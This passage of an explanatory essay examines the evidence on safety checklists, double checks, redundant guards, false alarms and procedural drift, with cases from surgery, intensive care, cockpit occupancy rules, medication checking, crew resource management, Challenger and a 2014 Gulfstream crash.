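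Low risk among Ontario's patients explains little of the difference in mortality results between Ontario and the eight hospitals. PSNet's *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, suggests that checklists may not help once complications are already rare. A fifth of the Ontario operations were on the eye, and about 61% were day surgery, compared with about 10% in the eight hospitals. But the results were much the same for patients at higher risk. Deaths fell from 1.71% to 1.58% among patients who stayed in hospital and from 4.51% to 4.12% among emergency patients. These falls of 8% and 9% were close to the overall figure, and neither was statistically significant.

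Ontario's policy may also have failed to win over the staff. Avery Nathens, chief of surgery at a Toronto hospital, told Healthy Debate that surgical chiefs had to introduce the list whether or not they believed in it. Reminders will not help with a surgeon who never endorsed the list. To check for this problem, Urbach and colleagues compared hospitals that adopted the list early with those that waited, assuming the early adopters were keener, and found no difference in results. But adoption dates are a crude measure of enthusiasm, especially when 37 of the 101 hospitals started in the same month. Nearly all the hospitals ran some training or education, although the province did not require formal team training.

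Finally, the 2009 study may have overstated the effect. It had no comparison group, and its hospitals had volunteered and had a local leader and the administration's support. Hospitals with good results are also more likely to publish them. Among the 101 hospitals in the Ontario data, complications fell significantly at six and rose significantly at three, while chance alone would produce about five significant changes. If only the six had published their results, the checklist would have looked very effective.

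The two most convincing explanations are that the first study overstated the checklist's benefit and that the checklist was used poorly in Ontario, and both could be true. Explanations based on the length of the study or the patients' lower risk fit the data much less well.

### Later trials and programmes

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports the strongest trial of the WHO list, conducted in two Norwegian hospitals in 2009–10. The trial used a *stepped-wedge* design, in which every group eventually gets the treatment, but in random order. Five surgical specialties adopted the list one after another, three to four weeks apart. The researchers could use the specialties still waiting to check whether results were improving without the list.

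Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% when teams completed all three parts of the checklist. Across all operations after the checklist was introduced, including the roughly a quarter in which teams skipped some or all of it, the rate was 12.4%. The average hospital stay fell from 7.8 to 7.0 days. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this difference could be due to chance.

The trial randomised only five groups, however, so the patients treated with and without the list were not alike. Orthopaedic operations were 33% of the total before the list and 55% afterwards, and they had far fewer complications than heart and chest surgery. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for this and still found that the odds of a complication were about twice as high without the list. But the adjusted analysis left out operations in which teams had not completed the list. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently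 Improved*, a review of 25 studies, criticises this exclusion because the hospitals did not record why those teams had failed to comply. The list probably did reduce complications, but the size of the reduction is less certain than it would normally be after a randomised trial.

The same review describes a smaller trial in India that randomly assigned 700 individual patients to surgery with or without the list. Deaths, bleeding and wound complications were less common with the list, but the overall complication rate was no lower. The surgical teams knew which group each patient was in, and a team that has learnt the list may well apply some of it to everyone.

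*Causal analysis of World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist implementation quality* (Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues, 2019) examines how the list might work at one of the Norwegian hospitals. With the list, more patients received antibiotics before the first cut (63.1%, up from 54.5%) and more had warming blankets (42.4%, up from 35.3%). Surgical infections fell by half, from 7.4% to 3.6%. Even if antibiotics and blankets are as protective as the study estimates, a rough calculation suggests that their extra use would have cut infections by only about an eighth. Better teamwork, other steps on the list or the change in the mix of operations may account for some of the rest.

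South Carolina tried a voluntary checklist programme. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017), whose lead author also led the eight-hospital study, reports that 14 hospitals completed the programme by the end of 2013. The death rate at these hospitals within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013, while the rate at the state's 44 other hospitals went from 3.50% to 3.71%. The two groups' death rates had followed similar trends before the programme began.

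That is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but the hospitals that completed the programme chose to do so. They may have had better managers or been improving in other ways. Besides the checklist, the programme included education shared between hospitals and work to change their culture, according to PSNet. In Medical Xpress (2017), the surgeon Atul Gawande, who helped lead the 2009 study, said lists will not reduce deaths "if surgical teams treat them as just ticking a box".

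Scotland introduced the checklist nationally as part of a broader patient-safety programme. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarises a study of more than five million hospital admissions there between 2000 and 2014. Surgical mortality was falling by 0.003 percentage points a year before the checklist, 0.069 while hospitals were introducing it and 0.019 afterwards. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement, so a general advance in hospital care is an unlikely explanation. Other parts of the safety programme could still have contributed to the fall.

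González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, assessed three meta-analyses of the WHO checklist. All three found fewer deaths, by 23% to 25%, and fewer complications, by 27% to 44%. He rated confidence in these results as "critically low" because the meta-analyses drew mostly on observational studies and had weak methods, including for handling unpublished results. A reduction in deaths of between 11% and 20% is a reasonable guess at the checklist's effect, since that range falls within all three confidence intervals and Ontario's. The evidence doesn't exclude a smaller effect or none.

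### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

Another famous medical checklist had even more striking results, but an attempt to repeat them shows how hard it is to attribute them to the checklist. In 2006 Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported on the Keystone project, which aimed to prevent bloodstream infections from central lines, catheters inserted into large veins. Its checklist covered a few well-established practices, such as washing hands, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine and covering the patient with sterile drapes. In 103 intensive care units in Michigan, the median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months. The average fell from 7.7 to 1.4 over about a year and a half.

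The checklist was only one part of what the units did. Each appointed a doctor and a nurse to lead the work, trained its staff and put the necessary supplies together on a cart. Units regularly received their infection rates from the project. Nurses watched doctors insert the lines and, except in an emergency, had authority to stop any doctor who skipped a step.

The checklist made these other measures easier to carry out. It gave doctors a short, agreed standard and nurses specific steps to watch for. A nurse who objected could point to a missing drape instead of questioning a doctor's skill. But without the authority to intervene, she could have done little more than record the omission. The study did not test the parts separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

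England tried to repeat this success with a programme called Matching Michigan, which intensive care units joined in stages from 2009. Julian Bion and colleagues reported in 2013 that infections in adult units had fallen from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter days. However, rates were also falling in units that had not yet joined, and joining did not speed up the decline. Bion and colleagues concluded that the fall was probably part of a wider reduction in hospital infections, which England had been campaigning against for years.

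Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues observed some of the English units and found that the programme made little difference in most of them. Staff often felt they already followed the recommended practices, and some resented what they saw as another order from above. This resembles the complaint about Ontario. The English findings do not show that Keystone failed in Michigan, where infections started higher and fell very quickly. But the Michigan study, unlike the English one, had no units waiting to join, so it could not separate the project's effect from a wider trend.

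### Telling use from ticking

A reported compliance rate of 99% measures how often someone filled in the form. In Ontario, an operating-room nurse often judged whether the team had completed the checklist, and the hospital then published the figure under its own name, so everyone involved had a reason to tick the box. The table lists what a manager could look at instead.

| What to look at | Suggests use | Suggests ticking |
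|---|---|---|
| Records compared with observation | The two roughly agree | Records near 100%, observation far lower |
| Conduct of the pause | One person reads aloud while the others stop and answer | Someone fills in the form while the others carry on |
| Sign out | The team does it before the surgeon leaves | The team skips it or someone completes it later |
| Errors caught | Staff report some, with details | Nobody can recall any |
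| Patient care | Antibiotic timing improves as compliance rises | Compliance rises and care stays the same |

As with hand washing, observers may overestimate compliance, so video recordings or unannounced visits are more reliable than an expected audit. Observers should also record how the team runs the checklist. In the first round of a small audit reported in *Surgical safety checklist compliance*, teams performed the sign in at 65% of 23 operations but read it aloud at only 13%. After training, they performed it more often (81%) but still hardly ever read it aloud.

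Teams skip the sign out more than any other part of the checklist. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* cites an Australian study in which teams used the list at the start of 99% of operations and at the end of 2%. This may be because the first two pauses come just before an obvious event, the anaesthetic or the first cut, while the end of an operation has no such cue. Hospitals could try tying the sign out to a fixed step, such as the final sponge count, before blaming the staff.

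Alberta's response to its poor audit is a good model. The health service repeated the audit every month and sent each hospital its results. Auditors also recorded "good catches", when a team using the list found something it had missed, such as an allergy. These gave sceptical surgeons a reason to take the list seriously, and by 2014 audited compliance was above 90%. The evidence that patients benefited is weaker. John Kortbeek, who led surgery in the Calgary area, said the area had gone from four wrong-site operations a year to none after the list was introduced in 2011, but Alberta had published no figures on deaths or complications.

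A manager can also ask the nurses when one of them last stopped an operation because of an answer to a checklist item, and how the surgeon reacted. If nobody can remember this happening, staff may be reading out the items without feeling able to act on the answers.

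## Adding a second check: independence, slack and false alarms

Two people who check the same work should miss far fewer errors than one. If each misses 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Hospitals rely on this when they have two nurses check a dose, as do airlines when they have two pilots check a switch. But the 1% figure holds only if nothing hides the same error from both people and each looks as carefully as they would alone.

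### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose that 5% of errors come from something that would fool anyone, such as a misprinted label or a faulty gauge. If each checker still misses 10% of errors overall, they miss all of these and about 5.3% of the rest. The share that both miss is then

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.053²) ≈ 0.053, or 5.3%.

That is about half of what one checker would miss, but five times the 1% that simple multiplication predicts. A third checker would lower the figure only to about 5.0%, and even a hundred could not get it below 5%. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Checking in a different way, such as scanning a barcode instead of asking someone else to read the same label, helps more than adding people.

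People may also relax because they know that someone else is checking. If two checkers each miss a share *q* of errors, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss *q*². Two people who each miss 20% therefore miss only 4% together, so even with moderate slack they do better than one careful person who misses 10%. The careful person does better only when each of the two misses more than about 32%, or about 27% if 5% of errors would fool anyone.

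A 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues suggests that a second person can add very little. Participants monitored a simulated flight with an imperfect automated aid. Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss the problems the aid failed to flag. Both crew members relied on the same aid, and they may also have relied on each other, so either a common cause or slack could explain the result.

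### Sagan's case against more guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the facilities less secure.

His most original point was that a guard working for the attackers can be a common cause of failure, because an insider who knows the patrols and alarms can defeat the other guards too. If one guard in 1,000 would help an attacker, a site with 10 guards has about a 1% chance of employing one, and a site with 100 has nearly a 10% chance. Sagan also warned of "social shirking", which is the slack described above, and of overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take more risks.

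Extra safeguards also add complexity, and their parts can interact in ways nobody planned. Late in the design of the Fermi reactor near Detroit, engineers added a metal plate as a safety feature. In 1966 the plate came loose inside the reactor and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), Don Norman, who writes about the design of everyday technology, agreed with Sagan and thought that many attempts to improve security weaken it. Others have viewed redundancy more favourably. Martin Landau argued in 1969 that overlapping offices let a government work reliably even though each office is unreliable. In 1987 Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described American aircraft carriers on which several people watch every landing and even the most junior sailor on deck must stop operations if they see a danger.

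These accounts are compatible. A carrier's crew handles many landings a day, so its officers soon notice someone who has stopped paying attention, whereas a guard may wait a whole career for an attack that never comes, and slack can go unnoticed for years. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a generic security system as managers added guards. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common causes. The simulation shows that the argument is coherent, but finding out how often extra guards do harm would require observing real ones.

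### The second person in the cockpit

The reinforced cockpit door is a recent example of a safeguard that created a new danger. Airlines fitted these doors after 2001 to keep hijackers out. On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525, waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, locked the door and flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Lubitz had received treatment for mental health problems in the months before, according to DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* (2017).

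Within days the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2015), recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or find an equivalent protection. American airlines already had a flight attendant or another crew member enter the cockpit when one pilot left. Fortune (2015) pointed out that a pilot who wanted to lock the door would then have to overpower a colleague. EASA's recommendation was not binding, but all the German airlines adopted it.

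The rule was unpopular with those who had to follow it. In early 2016 EASA received answers from more than 3,700 people and organisations, 86% of them individual pilots. To keep pilots from dominating the results, it kept every answer from airlines, authorities and trade associations but only a sample of the others. EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) reports that, of the 268 respondents left, 81 thought the measure effective and appropriate, 165 did not and 22 had no opinion. Those who saw new risks most often mentioned security, and some mentioned distraction and extra work for cabin crew. The alternatives respondents suggested most often were better medical and psychological screening and support from fellow pilots.

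That July EASA relaxed its advice and told airlines to assess the risk themselves. A spokesman quoted by RTÉ described the assessment as "how well do you know your crew and how well do you control risks". The German airlines dropped the rule in 2017. According to the Associated Press (2017), they objected to the "frequent and predictable opening of the cockpit door". The Local's *Airlines to overturn two-person cockpit rule, two years after Germanwings crash* (2017) reports that they also compared 1,074 hijackings since 1931 with four other cases of pilot suicide, two of them with the pilot alone in the cockpit.

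This comparison is weak because many of the hijackings happened before airlines had reinforced doors, and the total does not show how many more would succeed if a flight attendant entered the cockpit whenever a pilot left. The door has to open for the pilot anyway. The survey was not much better evidence, because it measured opinions of the rule rather than its effects, and EASA warned that the answers might not be representative.

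In May 2026 EASA reinstated its original preference. *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) says the rule has not introduced risks greater than that of a pilot being locked out, based on experience in countries such as the United States, China and Japan, and at European airlines that had kept the rule voluntarily. The bulletin gives no figures for this. It lists Germanwings and a 2013 crash in which a Mozambican captain had locked out his co-pilot, but its stated aim is to protect against a pilot falling ill while alone in the cockpit.

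That had happened on a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt to Seville in February 2024, when the co-pilot fainted while the captain was in the lavatory. *Lufthansa flight flew without a pilot for 10 minutes after copilot fainted* (Stambaugh, 2025) reports that the autopilot kept the aircraft, with 205 people on board, flying steadily. The captain tried the normal door code several times and then an emergency code, but the co-pilot recovered enough to open the door before the emergency code took effect. *Single Pilot Operations?*, by Malta's accident investigators (BAAI), points out that medical examinations can reduce the risk of such an episode but not eliminate it.

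A flight attendant in the cockpit is much more useful when a pilot faints than when a pilot means to crash. If the pilot collapses, the attendant only has to notice and open the door, but a pilot who means to crash can lie, wait for a better moment or attack. EASA's conditions are suited to responding to a collapse. The attendant must know how to work the door and raise the alarm, must stay out of the pilots' seats and should have over a year's experience. The attendant should not be the senior member of the cabin crew, whom passengers may need in an emergency. Airlines should also keep the door open as briefly as possible. The recommendation is still not mandatory, and an airline can choose not to follow it if it shows its national authority that other measures are equally safe.

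### Checking medicines twice

Hospitals have used double checks for decades, especially on children's wards, where a misplaced decimal point can be fatal. One nurse prepares the drug, and a second verifies the patient, drug and dose. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from scratch. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by saying "That's five milligrams, isn't it?"

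*Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) reviewed the evidence on whether double checking works. It found 16 studies, most of which had asked staff for their opinions, and only one clinical trial. The trial took place on three Australian wards for elderly patients, which switched between single and double checking. Errors fell from 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse to 2.12 with two. At a British children's hospital, 130 of the 195 medication errors reported over five years had happened despite a double check. We can learn little about the check's value from that figure without knowing how many errors it stopped.

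*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and rated only three of them good. None measured harm to patients. The Australian trial is weaker evidence than it first appears, because error rates fell on all the wards during the study and its records relied partly on staff reporting their own errors. In a later trial with insulin, double checking seemed to reduce errors, but the researchers counted them by anonymous self-report in the double-check group and from medical records in the other.

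One of the three good studies observed 1,058 doses at a Finnish hospital and found that the odds of an error were 56% lower with a double check. Another tested 43 pairs of nurses on a simulated patient, with two planted errors. All the pairs who had to double-check noticed the wrong drug, compared with 54% of those who did not. Only 33% of the double-checking pairs noticed the wrong dose, compared with 9% of the others. The two groups handled different drugs, so nurses may have been more careful with the one they knew to be dangerous.

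*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021) is the most informative study. Observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses, and recorded whether the double check for each dose was independent, primed, incomplete or missing. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

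| Doses for which the hospital required a double check | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or no check | 231 | 6.5% |

An audit that counted signatures would probably have shown excellent compliance. Yet the odds of an error were only 11% lower when a required double check was completed than when it was not, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The study gives no good evidence that primed checks work, though it does not rule out a useful benefit. It included too few independent checks to show whether those work.

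The results were better when nurses chose to double-check. They did so for 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the hospital did not require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses than for the rest. The nurses may have concentrated on doses they were unsure about and checked them properly. Careful nurses may also be more likely to ask for a second check, in which case the check itself explains less of the difference.

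Primed checks save effort, which matters because each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnography of children's wards, describes primed checks as largely a performance to satisfy the two-signature rule. One nurse who had given the same dose for several shifts said "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". This reasoning is usually sensible, but it means that if Wednesday's dose was wrong, later checks will probably miss the error too.

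*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (2026), a review of 14 studies by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of a free colleague among the reasons nurses skip checks. Nurses also skip checks they think are unnecessary. Reminders could solve only the problem of interruptions.

### Enabling a junior to object

A second checker who spots an error still has to say so. Koyama and colleagues mention junior nurses who hesitate to correct senior ones, and researchers saw this happen in the simulated-patient study. Airlines had met the same problem in the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. A flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear of the runway, but his captain said it was and carried on with the take-off.

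The following year, the captain of United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while he dealt with a landing-gear problem. The first officer and flight engineer mentioned the falling fuel level but never told him plainly that they had to land at once. The engines stopped and the aircraft crashed in a suburb, killing 10 of the 189 people on board. American investigators blamed the captain for not attending to the fuel and the others for not getting their concern across. They recommended teaching captains to involve their crews and teaching other crew members to be assertive.

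NASA held a workshop on the subject in 1979, and United began a training programme in 1981. This was the start of crew resource management, which taught pilots to brief each other, share out the work, invite doubts and voice their own. Early courses were mostly seminars on personality and leadership style, which some pilots disliked. In later courses, whole crews flew a realistic flight in a simulator and then discussed what they had said and done.

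One method is *graded assertiveness*, a series of increasingly direct statements. Robert Besco, a pilot and psychologist, proposed a version known as PACE, for probe, alert, challenge and emergency. The table shows how a first officer might use it if the captain descends too low on an approach.

| Step | What the first officer might say |
|---|---|
| Probe | "What's our minimum altitude here?" |
| Alert | "We're 100 feet below the minimum." |
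| Challenge | "We can't see the runway. We need to climb." |
| Emergency | "Climb now, or I'm taking control." |

The ladder lets a junior begin politely and escalate if the captain does not respond. The flight engineer at Tenerife got no further than a probe. An airline can also tell captains to treat a repeated objection as an order to stop, which leaves less for the junior to decide. Close to the ground there may not be time for four steps, so first officers have to practise starting near the top.

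Evaluations show that the training changes how people behave in exercises, but they provide little evidence about its effect on accidents. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies in 2001. Participants generally liked the training, and their attitudes and behaviour improved, but the reviewers could not establish whether flying had become safer. In a 2008 meta-analysis of 16 studies, Paul O'Connor and colleagues found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. Berman still saw first officers trap fewer of their captains' deviations than captains did of theirs.

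Julia Neily and colleagues reported in 2010 that surgical mortality had fallen by 18% at 74 American veterans' hospitals that had trained their teams and by 7% at 34 that had not yet. The hospitals were not randomly assigned, and the programme also introduced briefings and checklists, so speaking up may account for only part of the difference. In a randomised experiment published in 2016, Daniel Raemer and colleagues found that a simulation-based course on speaking up made no measurable difference to whether anaesthetists challenged a colleague in a later scenario.

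Pilots also have to notice an error before they can challenge it. Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes (2002), in *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety*, say that the courses generally made pilots better at challenging but often taught them little about monitoring. They cite a study of 37 accidents involving crew error, in which 84% featured poor monitoring or challenging. Accidents overrepresent such failures, because they happen only when nobody has caught the error in time. Audits of more than 2,000 ordinary flights are more informative, and they found that crews failed to detect 64% of their unintentional errors.

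Monitoring suffered partly because airlines rewarded other work. A first officer who stopped typing to watch a complicated taxi might be late with the take-off data, and the captain would notice the delay but not the extra safety. US Airways renamed the "pilot not flying" the "pilot monitoring" and moved announcements and briefings to quieter parts of the flight. Its audit had found that crews who briefed the approach after starting their descent made 1.6 times as many errors during the descent as crews who briefed it earlier. Simulator instructors also began to introduce subtle faults, such as an autopilot that failed to level off. Sumwalt and colleagues say that most pilots had learnt to watch for these faults by the third session, but the airline had not yet measured whether monitoring improved on real flights.

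### When most alarms are false

Every check that can catch an error can also raise a false alarm, and if errors are rare, false alarms will outnumber real ones even when the check is accurate. Suppose that one case in 1,000 contains an error, and a checker detects 90% of errors but objects to 5% of correct cases. In 100,000 cases there are 100 errors, of which the checker finds 90. The other 99,900 cases produce 4,995 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 56 is real.

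Adding a second, independent checker with the same accuracy can make this better or worse, depending on what happens when they disagree.

| Who can stop the case | Errors caught, of 100 | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 90 | 4,995 | 1 in 56 |
| Either of two checkers | 99 | 9,740 | 1 in 99 |
| Two checkers, only if they agree | 81 | 250 | 1 in 4 |

Letting either person stop the work catches the most errors. This suits dangers such as a fatal overdose, if a pause does little harm. Requiring both people to agree before stopping saves a lot of time but misses almost twice as many errors as one checker alone. The same arithmetic applies to the automated monitors that AI companies use on their models.

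Checking every alarm may be worthwhile even when only one in 56 is real, because at a minute per alarm, staff find an error for every hour or so of work. But in practice, people who have dismissed dozens of false alarms stop reading them closely, which is known as *alert fatigue*. If they dismiss nine alarms in ten without looking, a system that detects 90% of errors in effect detects 9%.

Clinicians often override the warnings in prescribing software. The software displays a warning when a doctor orders a drug that may interact with another, or that the patient may be allergic to, and the doctor can usually override it. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Thomas Isaac and colleagues (2009) studied over 230,000 alerts shown to 2,872 American clinicians, who accepted only 9% of the interaction warnings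 and 23% of the allergy warnings.

Overriding an alert can be the right decision, for example when it warns about combining two drugs that the patient has taken together safely for years. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined alerts to outpatient prescribers, who had overridden just over half of them, and judged about 53% of the overrides appropriate. The rest suggest that clinicians were also dismissing warnings they should have heeded.

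Reducing false alarms usually makes an alarm more credible than increasing its sensitivity does. In the worked example, a perfect detection rate would make one alarm in 51 real, while cutting false alarms from 5% to 0.5% would make about one in seven real. Using the original check only on cases where one in 50 contains an error would make about one in four real. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared a hospital that graded drug interaction warnings by severity with one that displayed them all the same way. Clinicians accepted all of the most severe warnings at the first hospital, where the software would not let them proceed otherwise, and 34% at the second. They accepted 29% of moderate warnings at the first hospital and 10% at the second.

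Making an alarm impossible to ignore has its own dangers. A randomised trial reported by Brian Strom and colleagues in 2010 tested an almost unavoidable block on prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with a particular antibiotic. The block got the desired response 57% of the time, compared with 14% for an ordinary warning, but the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

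### When to add a check and when to remove one

A check is worth having if, over the same number of cases,

errors prevented × average harm per error > time spent checking + cost of false alarms.

"Errors prevented" means the drop in errors that get past everyone, not the number the second person catches. If the first nurse relaxes, the second will have more to catch, so a rise in catches can be a sign that the check is making things worse. Comparing final error rates with and without the check automatically accounts for slack and common causes.

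The Australian trial gives a rough idea of how much nursing time it takes to prevent harm with a second check. Using two nurses prevented 0.86 recorded errors per 1,000 doses and took an extra 17.1 hours, or about 20 hours per error prevented. Koyama and colleagues put the share of errors that do harm at 1% to 4%. At that rate, sparing one patient harm would take between 500 and 2,000 hours of nursing time. The true figure could be much lower, since the trial's records probably missed many errors. For a drug with which one error in three does harm, the same calculation gives about 60 hours.

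This favours independent checks on the few most dangerous drugs over primed checks on everything. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices reaches a similar view in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*, as do Zhao and colleagues. In *Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey, units that double-checked only the preparation of high-risk drugs detected errors better than those that checked every drug, though the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

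Before adding a second checker, a manager should ask what would fool both checkers, and whether another source of information would expose it. Someone then has to test whether the check works as described. *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with deliberate errors, found that participants performed a median of only one of the seven items in a double check. A hospital with this result could give staff the time and space to do the check properly, or limit it to fewer drugs. If neither worked, it should remove the check, because other staff tend to be less careful when they see a signature for a check that nobody did properly.

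A check may catch few errors because errors are rare or because people take more care when they expect someone to look, so a low count alone doesn't justify removing it. It is safer to drop the check on a few wards first and compare their error rates with those of the other wards. That method fails for disasters so rare that no trial would include one. In those cases, the decision has to weigh what the check could plausibly prevent against the burden it imposes, and it is reasonable to keep a light check until those who want to remove it can show that something else would prevent the same harm. EASA took this approach to proposals for airliners with a single pilot. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that a three-year study found too little evidence that current technology could make up for the loss of cross-checking and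 the risk of illness or fatigue.

Regulators often let people drop a check if they meet certain conditions, and someone then has to verify that they do. From 1984 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let some operators fly certain Cessna Citation business jets with one pilot instead of two. In a review that began in 2024, it found widespread breaches of the terms, including incomplete records and simulator training that did not follow the rules. aerokurier's *Single Pilot-Verbot für Cessna Citation-Modelle* (2026) reports that the FAA withdrew or refused to renew the exemptions of 13 of the 14 operators and has required two pilots on these jets since 29 September 2026. The FAA estimated that exempted jets flown by one pilot had been in accidents about twice as often as similar models certified for one pilot. An organisation that drops a check should decide beforehand what evidence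 would make it restore the check, and who will collect that evidence.

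## Detecting drift and making it safe to report

A second checker can catch a colleague who forgets a step, but not if both of them stopped doing it years ago. Drift usually begins with a shortcut that saves a little time and does no harm. Each time nothing goes wrong, the skipped step looks less necessary, and newcomers learn the job the way their colleagues do it. The written rule stays the same, and people may sincerely recite it to an auditor.

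### The Challenger launch decision

The best-known study of this process concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of a booster rocket, letting hot gas escape. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. The temperature at lift-off was 36°F (2°C).

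A presidential commission found that O-rings had been damaged on shuttle flights for years and that NASA managers had broken internal rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan first studied the case as an example of misconduct. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she worked on that assumption for a year before checking the three most controversial violations against NASA's procedures. The managers had followed the rules in each case, so she abandoned her hypothesis and reconstructed every decision about the boosters from 1977 to 1985.

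In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan described how shuttle engineers came to accept damage to the O-rings, a process she called the *normalisation of deviance*. The original design did not allow for any O-ring damage. When a flight came back with a damaged one, engineers investigated, made a fix and judged the remaining risk acceptable. The next shuttle returned safely, which seemed to prove them right. They then compared new damage with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the design. By 1986 scorched O-rings were familiar, and the engineers who objected to launching in the cold had too little data to persuade anyone.

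This case doesn't quite fit the earlier definition of drift, because a drifting pilot departs from a rule that remains in force, while NASA used official reviews to change the standard as the practice changed. An auditor checking whether managers had followed procedure would have found little wrong. To see the problem, someone had to compare the latest flights with the designers' original requirements.

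The philosopher Robert Allinson thought that Vaughan had excused the people responsible for the disaster. In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (1998), he objects to her calling it a "mistake", which in his view hides both the choices people made and their accountability for them. He points to her own evidence that top officials had purposely weakened the internal safety system and cut spending on testing. NASA had also chosen Thiokol's booster although its engineering ranked last of the four designs. Allinson argues that the danger obliged middle managers to tell their superiors about the engineers' objections, even if no rule did. Senior managers later testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had known.

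He also cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission. NASA had claimed a safety margin of three for the O-rings. Feynman compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The beam was never meant to crack, so the bridge has no margin. NASA's management put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 launches, and Feynman put it at about 1 in 100. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions.

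Allinson is right that Vaughan's account fits some people better than others. It explains how engineers and middle managers could come to see damaged seals as normal without anyone deciding to gamble. It explains much less about the budget cuts, which senior officials chose. But he treats "mistake" as something trivial, while Vaughan argued that well-meaning people following the rules can produce a catastrophe. If she is right, punishing rule-breakers would not have prevented the disaster. In 2003 NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after years of accepting another recurring fault, foam that broke off the fuel tank and struck the craft. Vaughan worked with the board that investigated the loss, and its findings were similar to hers.

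### The Bedford crash

Vaughan had to reconstruct drift from an archive, but investigators of a 2014 crash could count it. On the night of 31 May, the crew of a Gulfstream G-IV business jet tried to take off from Bedford, Massachusetts, with the gust lock still holding the controls, the same mistake that had destroyed Boeing's Model 299 in 1935. The jet ran off the end of the runway into a ravine and caught fire, killing all seven people on board.

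Moving the controls through their full range before take-off would have revealed the lock at once. The NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015) describes how investigators used the jet's data recorder to see whether the two pilots normally did this. They had not done a complete check before 98% of their previous 175 take-offs. Thomasnet, an industry news site, reports that they did a complete check twice.

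Both pilots were experienced and had flown together for about 12 years. A former colleague told investigators that the captain had memorised the checklists and did not normally ask for them. On the night of the crash, the voice recorder picked up no mention of any of the five checklists due before take-off.

The company had several safeguards that should have exposed the habit. Its manual required checklists and said pilots could be dismissed for wilfully disregarding procedures, but the chief pilot, who was responsible for enforcing these rules, was one of the two men in the cockpit. Examiners watched the captain use checklists properly in a simulator every year. The company passed an outside safety audit in 2012, but the auditors did not watch a flight, and the NTSB doubted that watching one would have revealed the full extent of the problem. The recorder had been storing evidence of the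 habit, but the company had no programme for reading it.

The NTSB thought "procedural drift" had probably played a part. It argued that two pilots who fly only with each other can drift in the same way, whereas airline pilots keep flying with new colleagues and need a common way of working. This is plausible, but both men died and couldn't be asked. The recorder shows a settled habit, so any drift that led to it must have happened earlier. They may even have decided long before that the check was pointless, in which case they had changed their minds rather than drifted.

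### How common the omission was

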